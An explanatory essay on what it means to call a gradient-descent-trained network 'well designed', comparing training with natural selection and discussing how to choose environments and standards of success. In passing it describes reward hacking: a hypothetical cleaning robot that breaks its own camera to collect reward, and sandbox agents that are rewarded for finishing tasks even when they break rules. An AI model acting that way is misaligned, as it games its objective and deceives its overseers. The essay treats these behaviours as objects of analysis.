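# What "well designed for its environment" can mean for systems shaped by gradient descent

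## What it means to call a trained system well designed for its environment

Biologists and philosophers call an organism well designed for its environment when its traits suit the conditions it faces and natural selection built them for doing so. Eyes and wings are the usual examples. Researchers now use similar language about artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and a training procedure sets those values by working through examples. In Sawicki, Berner and colleagues' *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), a survey with contributors from many fields, the physicist Sebastian Goldt describes training as a general way to obtain features "well-adapted to the input data and the task at hand". (Features are the properties of an input on which the network bases its answer.)

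Calling a trained network "well designed for its environment" could mean that it performs well, that training shaped it in a certain way, or that it suits the people who use it. A network can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. Telling them apart takes some background on natural selection and the training procedure.

### Natural selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection takes place wherever three conditions hold: individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour, some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations, so an advantage carries over. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in 1970, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) repeats them as the generally accepted summary.

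Arthur's illustration is a population of finches with either long or short beaks. Let p be the share of birds with long beaks and a their advantage, so that a = 0.1 means ten per cent more surviving offspring on average. In one generation the share changes by

Δp = a·p(1 − p) / (1 + a·p)

The share of long beaks rises from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one generation. Because the effect compounds, the same advantage takes long beaks from 1 to 99 per cent of the birds in just under a hundred generations.

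The two kinds of finch differ in fitness, the expected contribution of an organism or type to later generations. Because fitness is an expectation, a long-beaked bird killed by lightning before it breeds had the same fitness as any other long-beaked bird, even though it left no offspring.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured it for a particular effect. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George C. Williams called adaptation a "special and onerous concept" and wanted his colleagues to use the word sparingly. He was arguing against biologists who held that evolution selects whole species. In the chapter *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, he wrote that the only basis for selection is a gene's average effect on its own representation in future generations. If a trait benefits the herd, that alone is no reason to think it evolved to do so.

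Lewens (2008), in *Adaptation*, uses a screwdriver to show why a useful effect is not always a function. A screwdriver may be very good at levering the lid off a paint tin, but nobody designed it for that, so lifting lids is one of its effects and not its function. The same can be true of an organism's traits. Many biologists therefore distinguish adaptive traits, which raise fitness now, whatever their origin, from adaptations, which must have the right history. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, cautioned that natural selection does not inevitably lead to adaptation. Evidence that selection occurred in a population is therefore not yet evidence that a given trait is an adaptation.

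### Gradient descent and the stages of training

Training a network requires a number that scores its answers. This number, the training objective, is either a loss, which training pushes down, or a reward, which training pushes up. Gradient descent pushes a loss down by repeating one small change to the parameters:

s → s − η∇L

Here s is the network's current state, the full list of its parameters, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. The learning rate, η (eta), is a small positive number that scales the step. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, and the arrow means that the new list replaces the old one.

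Suppose a toy network has a single parameter s and the loss (s − 3)², and starts at s = 0, where the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the first step moves s to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The second moves s to 1.08 and the loss falls to about 3.69. The steps continue towards s = 3, where the slope is zero and the movement stops. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the procedure to finding low ground in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it. The ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, which may not be the deepest one.

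In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent. The examples come from a mix of inputs and situations called the training distribution, and nothing outside it contributes to the gradient.

A language model goes through several rounds of training, each with a different objective. Developers begin with next-word prediction on a huge body of text. The loss for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. A model fresh from this stage can be a poor assistant. Hanada notes that if a user asks it a question, it may produce more related questions, which is a fair guess at how a page of text might continue.

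Developers next fine-tune the model by continuing its training on instructions paired with suitable responses. One early project that Hanada describes used about a million pairs, and a later project used only a thousand carefully chosen ones. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and each step makes a response more probable in proportion to its reward. In the common version, people compare two responses at a time, developers train a separate reward model to predict which one people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* cites that year's International AI Safety Report as finding that work on improving capabilities increasingly focuses on refinements after the initial training.

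Developers train a chatbot to do at least three things: predict text, imitate good responses, and earn a high score from a model of human preferences.

### By result, by history, by purpose

Judged by its results, a system is well designed for an environment if it does well there. Reeve and Sherman proposed a similar definition of biological adaptation in 1993, which Lewens discusses. They count a variant as an adaptation if it has the highest fitness among a specified set of variants in a given environment, regardless of its history. To apply this definition, an assessor must specify both the environment and the set of alternatives. A neural network has no offspring to count, so the assessor also needs a standard other than fitness. That standard is an environmental demand, which is what a system must achieve in a stated environment to count as doing well there. The assessor must set the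 demand without looking at what the system does, because otherwise any system could pass.

In the historical sense, a system is well designed for an environment if some process shaped it to do well there. In Lewens's account, the philosopher Elliott Sober defines a trait as an adaptation for a task if it became common because selection favoured it for helping with that task. Lewens tests this definition on an absurd case. Suppose one fox is born with complete, working wings, catches more chickens than its rivals, and passes the wings on until most foxes have them. Under Sober's definition, the wings are adaptations for flying, even though selection only spread them and did not build them. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba also required selection to have built the trait for what it now does. Their stricter definition fits the word "design" better.

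Under the purpose reading, a system is well designed for an environment if it does what someone wants it to do there. People talk about tools this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a computer's trackpad, whose function is to move the cursor because a designer or user intended it for that. This reading hardly applies to wild organisms. Richard Dawkins does call an organ well designed if an intelligent engineer might have built it that way for some sensible purpose, but his engineer is imaginary. A neural network has real engineers, as well as owners and users, and they may all want different things from it.

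### A spam filter trained on old mail

Suppose a garden shop trains a spam filter by gradient descent on five years of its old mail. The staff have marked each message as spam or genuine, and the loss is high when the filter's labels differ from theirs. After training, phrases such as "lottery winner" and "unclaimed inheritance" make the filter more likely to label a message as spam.

Three years later, spammers have switched to fake delivery notices. The filter misses most of them, and the staff delete them by hand. The filter no longer does well in the shop's inbox or does what the staff want. It is still well designed in the historical sense, since its parameters have their values because those values helped sort this inbox's mail. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, point out that natural selection cannot accept a disadvantage now in anticipation of a later benefit. Gradient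 descent on an archive is similarly limited, because scams that nobody had yet sent could not affect the gradients.

Today's inbox can fairly be counted as a different environment from the one that shaped the filter, in which case the filter fails by history as well as by result. But history and result can differ even within one environment. If the shop had stopped training after a few steps, every change to the parameters would have served to reduce errors on the mail it was trained on, and the filter would still have sorted that mail badly.

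Suppose the shop gives a copy of its filter to the law firm next door. The firm's spam happens to be full of lottery wins, and the filter sorts 99 in 100 messages correctly, more than any other filter the firm could get. It is well designed for the firm's inbox by result, but not by history, because the firm's mail played no part in the training. It also fails by purpose, because the messages it gets wrong tend to be clients' letters about unclaimed inheritances, and the partners would put up with any amount of spam to avoid losing a client's letter.

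A system can be well designed only in the sense that it serves its user's purpose. For example, a computer security teacher might want to show a class how filters go out of date. She runs the shop's old filter on a fresh collection of scams, and it misses nearly all of them. This serves her purpose, even though the filter sorts the collection badly and nobody trained it on such messages or trained it to fail.

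An assessor could make result and purpose coincide by defining success as what the users want, which is often sensible for a commercial product. The assessor has to state that choice, because the share of messages sorted correctly is also an ordinary engineering measure, and using it leads to the opposite verdict at the law firm. Hanada similarly points out that a good score on a benchmark, a standard test developers use to compare models, does not show that a product meets its users' needs if the test does not reflect real use.

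### Why the choice of reading matters for prediction

Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it concerns how a system will behave in situations where nobody has yet observed it, and a common way to predict this is to reason from what developers trained the system for. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) applies this approach to language models. It predicts a model's performance from the problem the model must solve, which it divides into the training task, the training distribution and the architecture (the general form of the network). Much of what it finds is weakness, but the approach can also make a model look more impressive. For example, rot-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, and it is remarkable that a system built to predict next words can handle it at all.

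Predicting the result from a system's training history requires assuming that training worked and that the deployment environment, meaning the situations the model encounters in use and how its outputs affect them, resembles the training distribution in the respects that matter. Hanada imagines a set of photographs in which several huskies stand in front of snow. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the snow can give the same answers on those pictures, and so have the same loss, but they give different answers for a husky on a beach. Someone who knows only that developers trained the network to recognise dogs cannot tell which rule it follows.

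Predicting a system's behaviour from its intended purpose can go wrong in another way, because the training objective may differ from that purpose. Hanada retells a hypothetical case in which developers want a robot to clean a room and reward it whenever it detects no trash. A robot that breaks its own camera collects the reward and leaves the room dirty. The inference "we trained it to clean, so it will clean" fails here even if training worked perfectly, because training rewarded detecting no trash rather than cleaning. Someone who makes the alarming prediction that a system will pursue reward because training rewarded it is also inferring present behaviour, and perhaps a goal, from history, and has to justify that inference too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of predicting a system's behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have also assumes good design.

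An assessor who wants to call a trained system well designed for its environment, and to base predictions on that verdict, has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. Is gradient descent enough like natural selection to count as a process that produces design?
2. Which environment is at issue, and what must the system achieve there to count as doing well?
3. What is the best behaviour available in that environment under realistic limits, and how close does the system come to it?
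4. Did training favour the trait in question for its effect, or is the trait a by-product, a side effect of something else?
5. What are the network's parts for, given that theories of function disagree about whether past selection, present role or someone's intention settles the matter, and when does a part malfunction?
6. What happens when the environment changes, and how far does the record of evolution help in predicting it?
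7. If the verdict is favourable, what follows about the system's beliefs and goals?

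## Whether gradient descent is enough like natural selection to produce design

Natural selection can produce something as intricate as an eye because useful changes last and later changes build on them. Gradient descent also accumulates changes according to their effects, which is enough to make it a design process in the historical sense. But the two processes differ in ways that matter for anyone applying biological conclusions to training, such as the claim that selection maximises fitness.

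### One equation for populations and networks

The formal case for likeness starts from the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s. For any population whose members differ in some measurable trait θ (theta), the equation splits the change in the average trait over one generation into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w·Δθ)

Here θ̄ is the average of the trait, and w is relative fitness, a type's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The first term, Cov(w, θ), is positive when types with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term, E(w·Δθ), is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. If tall people have more children but a famine stunts every child, average height can fall even though the covariance is positive.

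The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites this as a law that covers training methods too:

Δθ = M·f + b + ξ

In this version θ can be a whole list of traits or parameters.

- f is the force, the slope of performance against each parameter. In a population it is the slope of the best-fitting line through a plot of fitness against the trait. In a network it is the gradient with its sign reversed, since performance rises as the loss falls.
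- M is the metric, which converts a slope into a distance moved. In a population it is the variance of the trait, and in plain gradient descent it is the learning rate.
- b is the bias, which covers systematic changes that do not come from the current slope. In a population these include differences between parents and offspring. In training the usual example is momentum, the practice of carrying part of the last step over into the next one.
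- ξ (xi) is noise that averages out to zero, such as the effect of picking a random batch of examples.

Suppose a population has three types, with θ = 1, 2 and 3, in equal numbers, and fitness is proportional to θ. Their relative fitnesses are then 1/2, 1 and 3/2. The variance of θ is 2/3 and relative fitness rises by 1/2 for each unit of θ, so M·f is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, because the three types now make up 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the population, and the average θ has gone from 2 to 2⅓. Offspring here are identical to their parents and luck plays no part, so b and ξ are zero. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 2/3 also moves a single parameter by 1/3 if it starts at θ = 2 on a slope of 1/2.

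In the next generation, the population is less varied, with a variance of 5/9, and relative fitness rises by only 3/7 per unit of θ, so the average goes up by about 0.24. The average can never pass 3 unless a mutation supplies a higher value. If the slope stays at 1/2 and the engineers leave the learning rate alone, the single parameter moves by another 1/3 each time and passes 3 on its fourth step. Frank's law fits both histories because M and f can take new values at every step, but it doesn't predict those values. M comes from the remaining variation in a population, whereas engineers choose a network's M or a rule for calculating it.

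Frank acknowledges that the law is at first "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", not an empirical hypothesis. He thinks its value lies in bringing together methods that different fields worked out separately. For example, he shows that Adam, a popular training method that combines momentum with a separate scaling for each parameter, has the same M·f + b structure as the standard equation for how traits evolve, once a momentum term is added to that equation.

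The Price equation can partition any kind of change, so applying it to a process cannot show that the process produces design. For example, it applies to a beach where waves wash the small pebbles away. The average pebble gets bigger and the covariance between size and survival is positive, but nobody would call the beach well designed. Researchers can still use the shared notation to match quantities in natural selection to quantities in gradient descent. A theorem about populations then carries over to networks if its proof uses only what the two processes have in common.

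Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, rely on a closer match, between natural selection and Bayesian learning. In the replicator equation, a simple model of selection, each type's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share times its fitness. In Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs, each hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the new evidence. The two calculations are identical. Bayesian learners tend not to settle on hypotheses that are too complicated for the evidence, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. Rappeport and Nitzan asked whether evolving populations also show this effect, called implicit regularisation.

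They simulated populations in which each type was a function that turned a cue, such as the temperature, into a trait. Some functions had more adjustable parameters than others, and the ideal response was itself a function with a known number of parameters. In any one generation, the fittest type usually belonged to the most complex class, but the class that took over in the long run was typically about as complex as the ideal response. The very flexible types succeeded largely by fitting chance features of one generation, so a different one was fittest each time. Growth rates multiply across generations, so one good generation is not enough. A type that grows by a factor of 1.8 and then shrinks by a factor of 0.4 ends up with 72 per cent of its original numbers, fewer than a type whose numbers stayed the same in both generations.

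This finding also applies to Bayesian learning because the mathematics is the same. Applying it to ordinary gradient descent needs a further argument, because a network in training is one function at a time, with no population of competing functions whose shares could rise and fall. The simulations also left out mutation, so they are about which existing types win, not how new ones arise.

### Selection without a population

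The lack of a population is the most obvious reason to deny that gradient descent is a kind of selection. Elliott Sober, for one, treats natural selection as something that happens only to populations. Arthur replies by describing a broader process, cumulative selection, of which natural selection is one case. He gives three conditions for it:

1. Variation: the system's features vary randomly over time.
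2. Differential persistence: some states last longer than others before they change.
3. Memory: how long the present state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted, so that changes can build on one another.

Arthur illustrates the idea with a combination lock, adapted from an example by Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels of letters, which must spell out a certain phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes. A single lock with no offspring thus reaches a result as improbable as any that a breeding population could have reached in that time.

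Arthur's conditions also exclude cases that the Price equation covers. Beads that fall through finer and finer meshes end up sorted by size, but no new variation appears, so he does not count the sieve as cumulative selection. His conditions exclude the beach for the same reason.

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent is enough like natural selection to produce design. Arthur treats the network as the system and its parameters as the system's features. The parameters vary at every step, with some randomness from the choice of examples. Parameters far from their best values tend to have steep gradients and change quickly, while those near their best values change slowly and so persist. A small learning rate keeps each state of the network close to the last one.

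The comparison with natural selection is weakest on persistence, because parameters can stay the same for reasons unrelated to performance. For example, one common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that sum is negative for every training example, the gradient for the neuron's weights is zero, so they stop changing, and the neuron contributes nothing. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state more persistent, and by that definition this neuron's weights could qualify. Assessing design requires a stricter test of whether the parameters took their values because those values reduced the loss.

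Arthur raises the objection that variation in gradient descent is not really random, because the gradient steers it. He answers that allowing biased search does little harm, and compares the case to selective breeding, where people control the variation among offspring and Lewontin's conditions still hold. The comparison is only partly convincing. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds mate, but the mutations in their eggs occur regardless of what the breeder wants. In gradient descent, the loss determines the change itself and there are no rejected offspring, so the process is more like a breeder editing the genome directly. Arthur's argument does not depend much on the gradient descent case, which he says he included "mostly to stimulate ideas".

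The objection is a stronger reason to avoid the word "selection" than the word "design". Engineers also make changes on purpose, and their products are the original examples of design. The historical sense requires that a system's features be there because of what they do. Gradient descent meets this requirement quite directly, since the sign and size of each adjustment depend on how it would affect the loss. Whether such a history also gives a network's parts functions is a separate dispute.

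### Computed slopes and blind mutations

Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter using a slope computed by an algorithm called backpropagation. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, nevertheless see a close analogy between modern machine learning and mid-twentieth-century evolutionary theory. They argue that in both, adaptation consists of many slight adjustments, and that neither explains much about how internal structure makes some changes easier than others.

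A short calculation shows how guessing can lead the same way as a computed slope. Suppose each offspring differs from its parent by a tiny random change m to a long list of numerical traits, and every direction of change is equally likely. Suppose also that its chance of surviving is proportional to 1 + m·g, where g is the gradient of fitness and m·g is the fitness that the change adds. The average change among survivors is then the average of

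m(1 + m·g) = m + m(m·g)

The m term averages to zero because each mutation m is as likely as its opposite. The average of m(m·g) points exactly along the fitness gradient g. So under these assumptions, blind mutation followed by selection climbs the gradient on average.

Natural selection finds improvements much less efficiently than gradient descent. Mutations are random, and in a space with a million dimensions, a random step typically has only about a thousandth of its length in the direction of the gradient. Most good mutations are also lost. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with an advantage of 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population, since the few individuals that first carry it may die for unrelated reasons. Gradient descent can give a parameter with a very small effect a very small push at every step, and those pushes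 add up, so it can tune details that natural selection would leave to chance. But gradient descent can only follow slopes, whereas natural selection can use a large change, such as an extra copy of a whole gene, even if no series of small improvements leads up to it.

The calculation also assumed that fitness stays the same across generations and that each offspring inherits from one parent, so it leaves out a good deal of biology. A real population can hold several types indefinitely or split into separate species, whereas one training run produces one network. Frank points out that averaging gradients over a batch makes stochastic gradient descent something like a population method, but the average is over many examples for a single network, not over many networks.

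The two processes also change different things. Natural selection changes genomes, which build brains that then do their own learning, whereas gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce a network's answers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, argued that evolution mostly designs the brain's learning algorithm, though he noted that some psychologists give learning a smaller role.

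Real selection can take place outside gradient descent. Developers may train several versions of a model, test them and keep one, and customers may give more work to AI agents that did the last job well. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of process, in which people copy some agents and discard others based on their behavior. A released model can therefore have some traits because of gradient descent and others because people chose it over the other versions.

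### When selection maximises fitness

For a fixed loss and a small enough learning rate, it is easy to prove that gradient descent makes progress. One step changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η|∇L|²

where |∇L| is the length of the gradient. A square cannot be negative, so the loss falls until the slope is zero. With random batches the same holds on average, as long as the steps are small enough.

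The fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930 by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, looks similar. Under this theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. The Price equation shows where this comes from. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is that of fitness with itself, which is its variance, and variances cannot be negative either. In the population of three types above, if fitness equals θ, average fitness rises by 1/3, its variance of 2/3 divided by its average of 2.

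But the other part of the Price equation remains. Offspring can be less fit than their parents because the climate has worsened, because useful combinations of genes have broken up, or because their competitors have improved. Fisher counted all of these as changes in the environment. Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's theorem is therefore only about the part of the change in fitness due directly to selection, which means that total fitness can still go down.

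Selection can lower a population's average fitness. Suppose some bacteria make a substance that helps every cell nearby, and others, the free riders, use it without making it. Let c be the share of makers, and suppose that makers have a fitness of 1 + 3c and free riders a fitness of 2 + 3c. A population made up entirely of makers has an average fitness of 4. But a free rider is always fitter than a maker in the same population, so selection favours free riders in every generation until they take over, and average fitness falls to 2.

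The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that average fitness can decline even if the fitness of each genotype is constant, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. There is therefore no general law that natural selection increases a population's average fitness.

The biologist Alan Grafen looked for maximisation in individual organisms instead of population averages. In his Formal Darwinism project, which he began around 2000, he proved links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimisation problem in which each organism picks the strategy that gives it the highest fitness. For example, if every organism already does as well as any available strategy allows, selection has nothing to act on. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* (2016), argues that neither these links nor Fisher's theorem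 amounts to a biologically significant principle of maximisation. Describing a population in which every organism has the best strategy does not prove that populations reach that state. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), is also sceptical that theory alone can justify treating organisms as maximisers of fitness.

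Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, take nearly the opposite view. Their first principle is that every evolving system has a loss function, the counterpart of fitness, that falls as the system evolves. This is a starting assumption of a very general theory, so it is not evidence that such a function always exists. The assumption is hard to believe for some populations. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each type has an advantage over one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that the shares of the three types rise and fall in a cycle. When the shares return to their earlier values, any loss that depends only on them must also return to its earlier value, so it cannot have fallen at every step.

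Here an assessor of neural networks has an advantage over a biologist, because the training objective is written down and, for next-word prediction on a fixed body of text, does not depend on what other networks do. The advantage shrinks when the objective does depend on other networks. If two networks learn rock-paper-scissors by playing each other, each one's best move changes whenever the other's strategy does, and their gradient steps can go in circles, as happens with the lizards. Birch's advice therefore applies to training as well, and it makes sense to check whether the objective stayed fixed before claiming that training pushed something towards a maximum.

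### A case where the process changes the optimum

Even in a fixed environment, knowing how often each condition occurs is not enough to work out the best behaviour. The standard example is bet-hedging, in which a parent spreads its offspring across several strategies because it cannot tell which will succeed. Some desert plants do this by producing seeds that sprout in different years.

Suppose that each generation meets either condition A, 70 per cent of the time, or condition B, 30 per cent of the time. Every offspring suits one condition or the other. Those that suit the condition that arrives double in number, and the rest die. Let q be the share of offspring suited to A. In an A generation the family grows by a factor of 2q, and in a B generation by a factor of 2(1 − q). Since these factors multiply over time, the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

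growth = 0.7·log(2q) + 0.3·log(2(1 − q))

| Share suited to A | Average factor per generation | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.32 | −0.07 |
| 100% | 1.40 | Dies out |

The expected number of descendants is highest if all the offspring suit A. After ten generations that strategy yields an average of about 29 descendants for each original member, but the average comes entirely from the 2.8 per cent of cases in which B never occurs and the family grows 1,024-fold. In all other cases the family is extinct. The long-run growth rate is highest at a 70/30 split, where it is roughly 8.6 per cent per generation. A 90/10 split gives more expected descendants than a 70/30 split, but a family that uses it almost certainly shrinks in the long run.

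This depends on all the offspring in a generation facing the same condition. If each met its own condition independently, the losses would even out within each generation, and it would be best to suit all of them to A. Brennan and colleagues, who apply the same mathematics to copies of an AI agent, also work out the case where failure is not always fatal. Here, if offspring suited to A left at least 30 per cent of their usual number of descendants in a B generation, suiting them all to A would again be best. A still occurs 70 per cent of the time in all of these versions.

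Training objectives can produce the same split. Suppose a network has to say which condition is coming, and gives A a probability of q. With the same logarithmic loss as in next-word prediction, its average loss is

−0.7·log q − 0.3·log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.7, which is also where the family grows fastest, because the growth rate is log 2 minus the loss. If a network instead picks A or B and gets a reward of 1 for being right, it gets the most reward by always picking A. Gradient descent can optimize either objective in the same environment.

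Brennan and colleagues found this difference in small networks that chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Across 144 situations, the environment rewarded one action or the other with certain frequencies. They trained some networks to predict which action the environment would reward. They trained others with the reinforcement learning method REINFORCE to repeat their own rewarded actions. After 20,000 rounds, a prediction network that kept training on its whole history had nearly matched the frequencies, and its choices fell only 0.0011 short of the best possible long-run growth rate. A prediction network that trained only on the newest observation fell 0.13 short, so training on the whole history also helped. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the more often rewarded action. They fell more than 1 short, and the gap was still growing. Brennan and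 colleagues caution that their networks are small and that language models may not behave the same way.

But a REINFORCE network that always takes the more often rewarded action is doing the right thing by its own objective. In the 70/30 environment, always picking A is right 70 per cent of the time, while picking A 70 per cent of the time is right only 58 per cent of the time. Always picking A is better if the goal is to be right as often as possible, but mixing the two actions is better if thousands of copies will face the same conditions and must not all fail together.

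## Naming the environment and the standard of success

In the 70/30 environment, always picking A is optimal under one payoff, and a 70/30 mixture is optimal under another. An assessor who chooses the payoff after seeing the behaviour can show that any behaviour is optimal, even one that everyone involved considers a failure. The assessor therefore has to settle the environment and the standard of success without looking at what the system does.

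### Any behaviour is optimal for some payoff

Take a system that gives one definite response in each situation. The proof that it is optimal takes two lines:

1. Pay 1 whenever a response is the one this system gives in that situation, and 0 otherwise.
2. The system earns 1 every time and nothing can earn more, so its behaviour is optimal.

By this argument, the garden shop's outdated spam filter is perfect for an owner who wants exactly the messages it lets through. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) credits Jan Leike and colleagues with a 2018 version of the argument in which the payoff may depend on everything that has happened so far, and adds a version in which the payoff depends only on the current situation and action. An even simpler way to reach the same verdict is to set the payoff to zero for everything. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability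 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that every behaviour is then as optimal as every other.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses a construction that goes further. Let Q(s, a) be any table that says how good each action a is in each situation s, counting its later consequences. There is always a reward that makes the table correct:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The last term is the best value available in the next situation s′, averaged over the situations that might come next. γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. R is whatever immediate reward makes the equation hold. A reward chosen this way can therefore justify a system's second and third choices as easily as its first.

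An assessor cannot identify the payoff just by asking what the system seems to be good at. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that nobody can infer what an agent wants from what it does without an assumption about how it plans. A father who loses to his daughter at chess may be a poor player trying to win or a good player trying to lose, and the same moves fit both explanations. An assessor argues in a circle by assuming that a system is good at getting what it pursues, using that assumption to infer its goal from its behaviour, and then concluding that it is good at achieving that goal.

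Watching the same agent in a second environment rules out some of the candidate rewards, which suggests a practical check. The assessor writes down the payoff, applies it unchanged to new situations, and sees whether the system still does well by it. A payoff of "1 for whatever it did" doesn't define success in a situation where the system has not yet acted.

Real cases of tailoring are usually less obvious. Someone who notices that a model gives long answers, and then decides that its users need thoroughness, has also fitted the payoff to the behaviour. A standard is safer if it comes from a source that existed before the test, such as the written training objective, the harm that errors do to people, or complaints that users had already made.

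### Four environments for one model

A language model meets at least four environments, and it can suit one while failing in another.

One possible environment is the **training text**. A model does well in it by giving each possible next word the probability with which that word follows in text of that kind. This environment is the easiest to describe, because the text is fixed and an assessor can count the words in it. Truthfulness is not part of the standard. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions two systems that would never state a falsehood if the training text contained none. One always answers "I don't know", and the other recites a training document at random. Both would fail this standard because they predict text very badly.

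Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model that fits its training text well should be expected to make things up, even if the text contains no errors. Their clearest case is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear only once suggest that many others never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that fits the text well learns how often people state a date as well as which dates they state, so it also states dates for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

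**The graders and tasks of reinforcement learning.** Here the standard is a high score. If the grader is a program that runs tests on code, the assessor can read the program. If it is a reward model, the standard is hidden in the parameters of another neural network. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, offer a method for putting it into words, called Obj-Disco. It starts from copies of the model that developers saved at intervals during training, and builds up a description one objective at a time:

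1. Find the prompts on which the description so far predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the responses to those prompts changed during training, and have it propose objectives in plain language, such as conciseness.
3. Pick the proposal that most improves the prediction.
4. Keep it if other language models, scoring responses from the plain wording alone, largely agree with its scores, and if those scores follow a smooth trend over training.

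On widely used open reward models, the resulting descriptions captured over 90 per cent of the reward's behaviour. In a case study on safety training, the method found an unintended incentive to discuss illegal acts more permissively. The method uses the model's responses, but the scores come from the grader, so a description can be wrong, unlike a payoff chosen to fit the model's behaviour. However, the method cannot detect anything the grader would have rewarded but the model never tried.

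In the deployment environment, the standard of success depends on the people who live with the results. Users also ask things that exams leave out, such as questions that lack context needed to answer them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included such questions and reports that when models answered them anyway, 52 per cent of the answers were wrong, and only 27 of 471 stated an assumption or mentioned the gap first. A person at a help desk would often do best to ask the customer what they meant.

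To describe a deployment environment, an assessor can sample real requests, track what happened after each answer, and estimate how much harm the errors caused. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harms ideal but impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Assessing a single product is easier because there is only one application and one group of users to study.

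If the environment is the developers and markets that decide which models survive, the standard of success is being kept and copied. Brennan and colleagues describe this kind of environment by how often it rewards each action in each situation. These frequencies don't include who judges or why, so an assessor could estimate them from records of which versions people kept. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task, the scorer rewards finishing 100 per cent of the time, even if the agent broke rules to do it.

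The best mix of actions depends on both the frequencies and how far the copies share one verdict, as in the bet-hedging example. Verdicts can be partly shared. For example, the environment might reward finishing the task 80 per cent of the time, with all copies facing the same verdict in only half of the generations. If an agent that does the unrewarded thing leaves no copies, growth is then fastest when 88 per cent of the copies go for the task. Small departures from the best share add up. After 100 generations, a line of agents whose growth rate is 0.01 per generation below the best is about 37 per cent as large as a line growing at the best rate.

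Developers keep or discard many models partly on the basis of their scores on public benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with some made-up details. If two models know the same things, but one says when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on nearly all of these tests, and a developer who releases the higher-scoring model will release the guesser.

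The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has proposed the behavioral selection model as a general principle for predicting what such pressures produce. Under this model, we should expect an AI system to have patterns of thought that cause it to behave in ways that get those patterns selected. Applying the model requires specifying when selection takes place. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raised the case of systems that keep learning after release, so that training and deployment are no longer separate periods. An assessor of such a system has to specify a date as well as an environment. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

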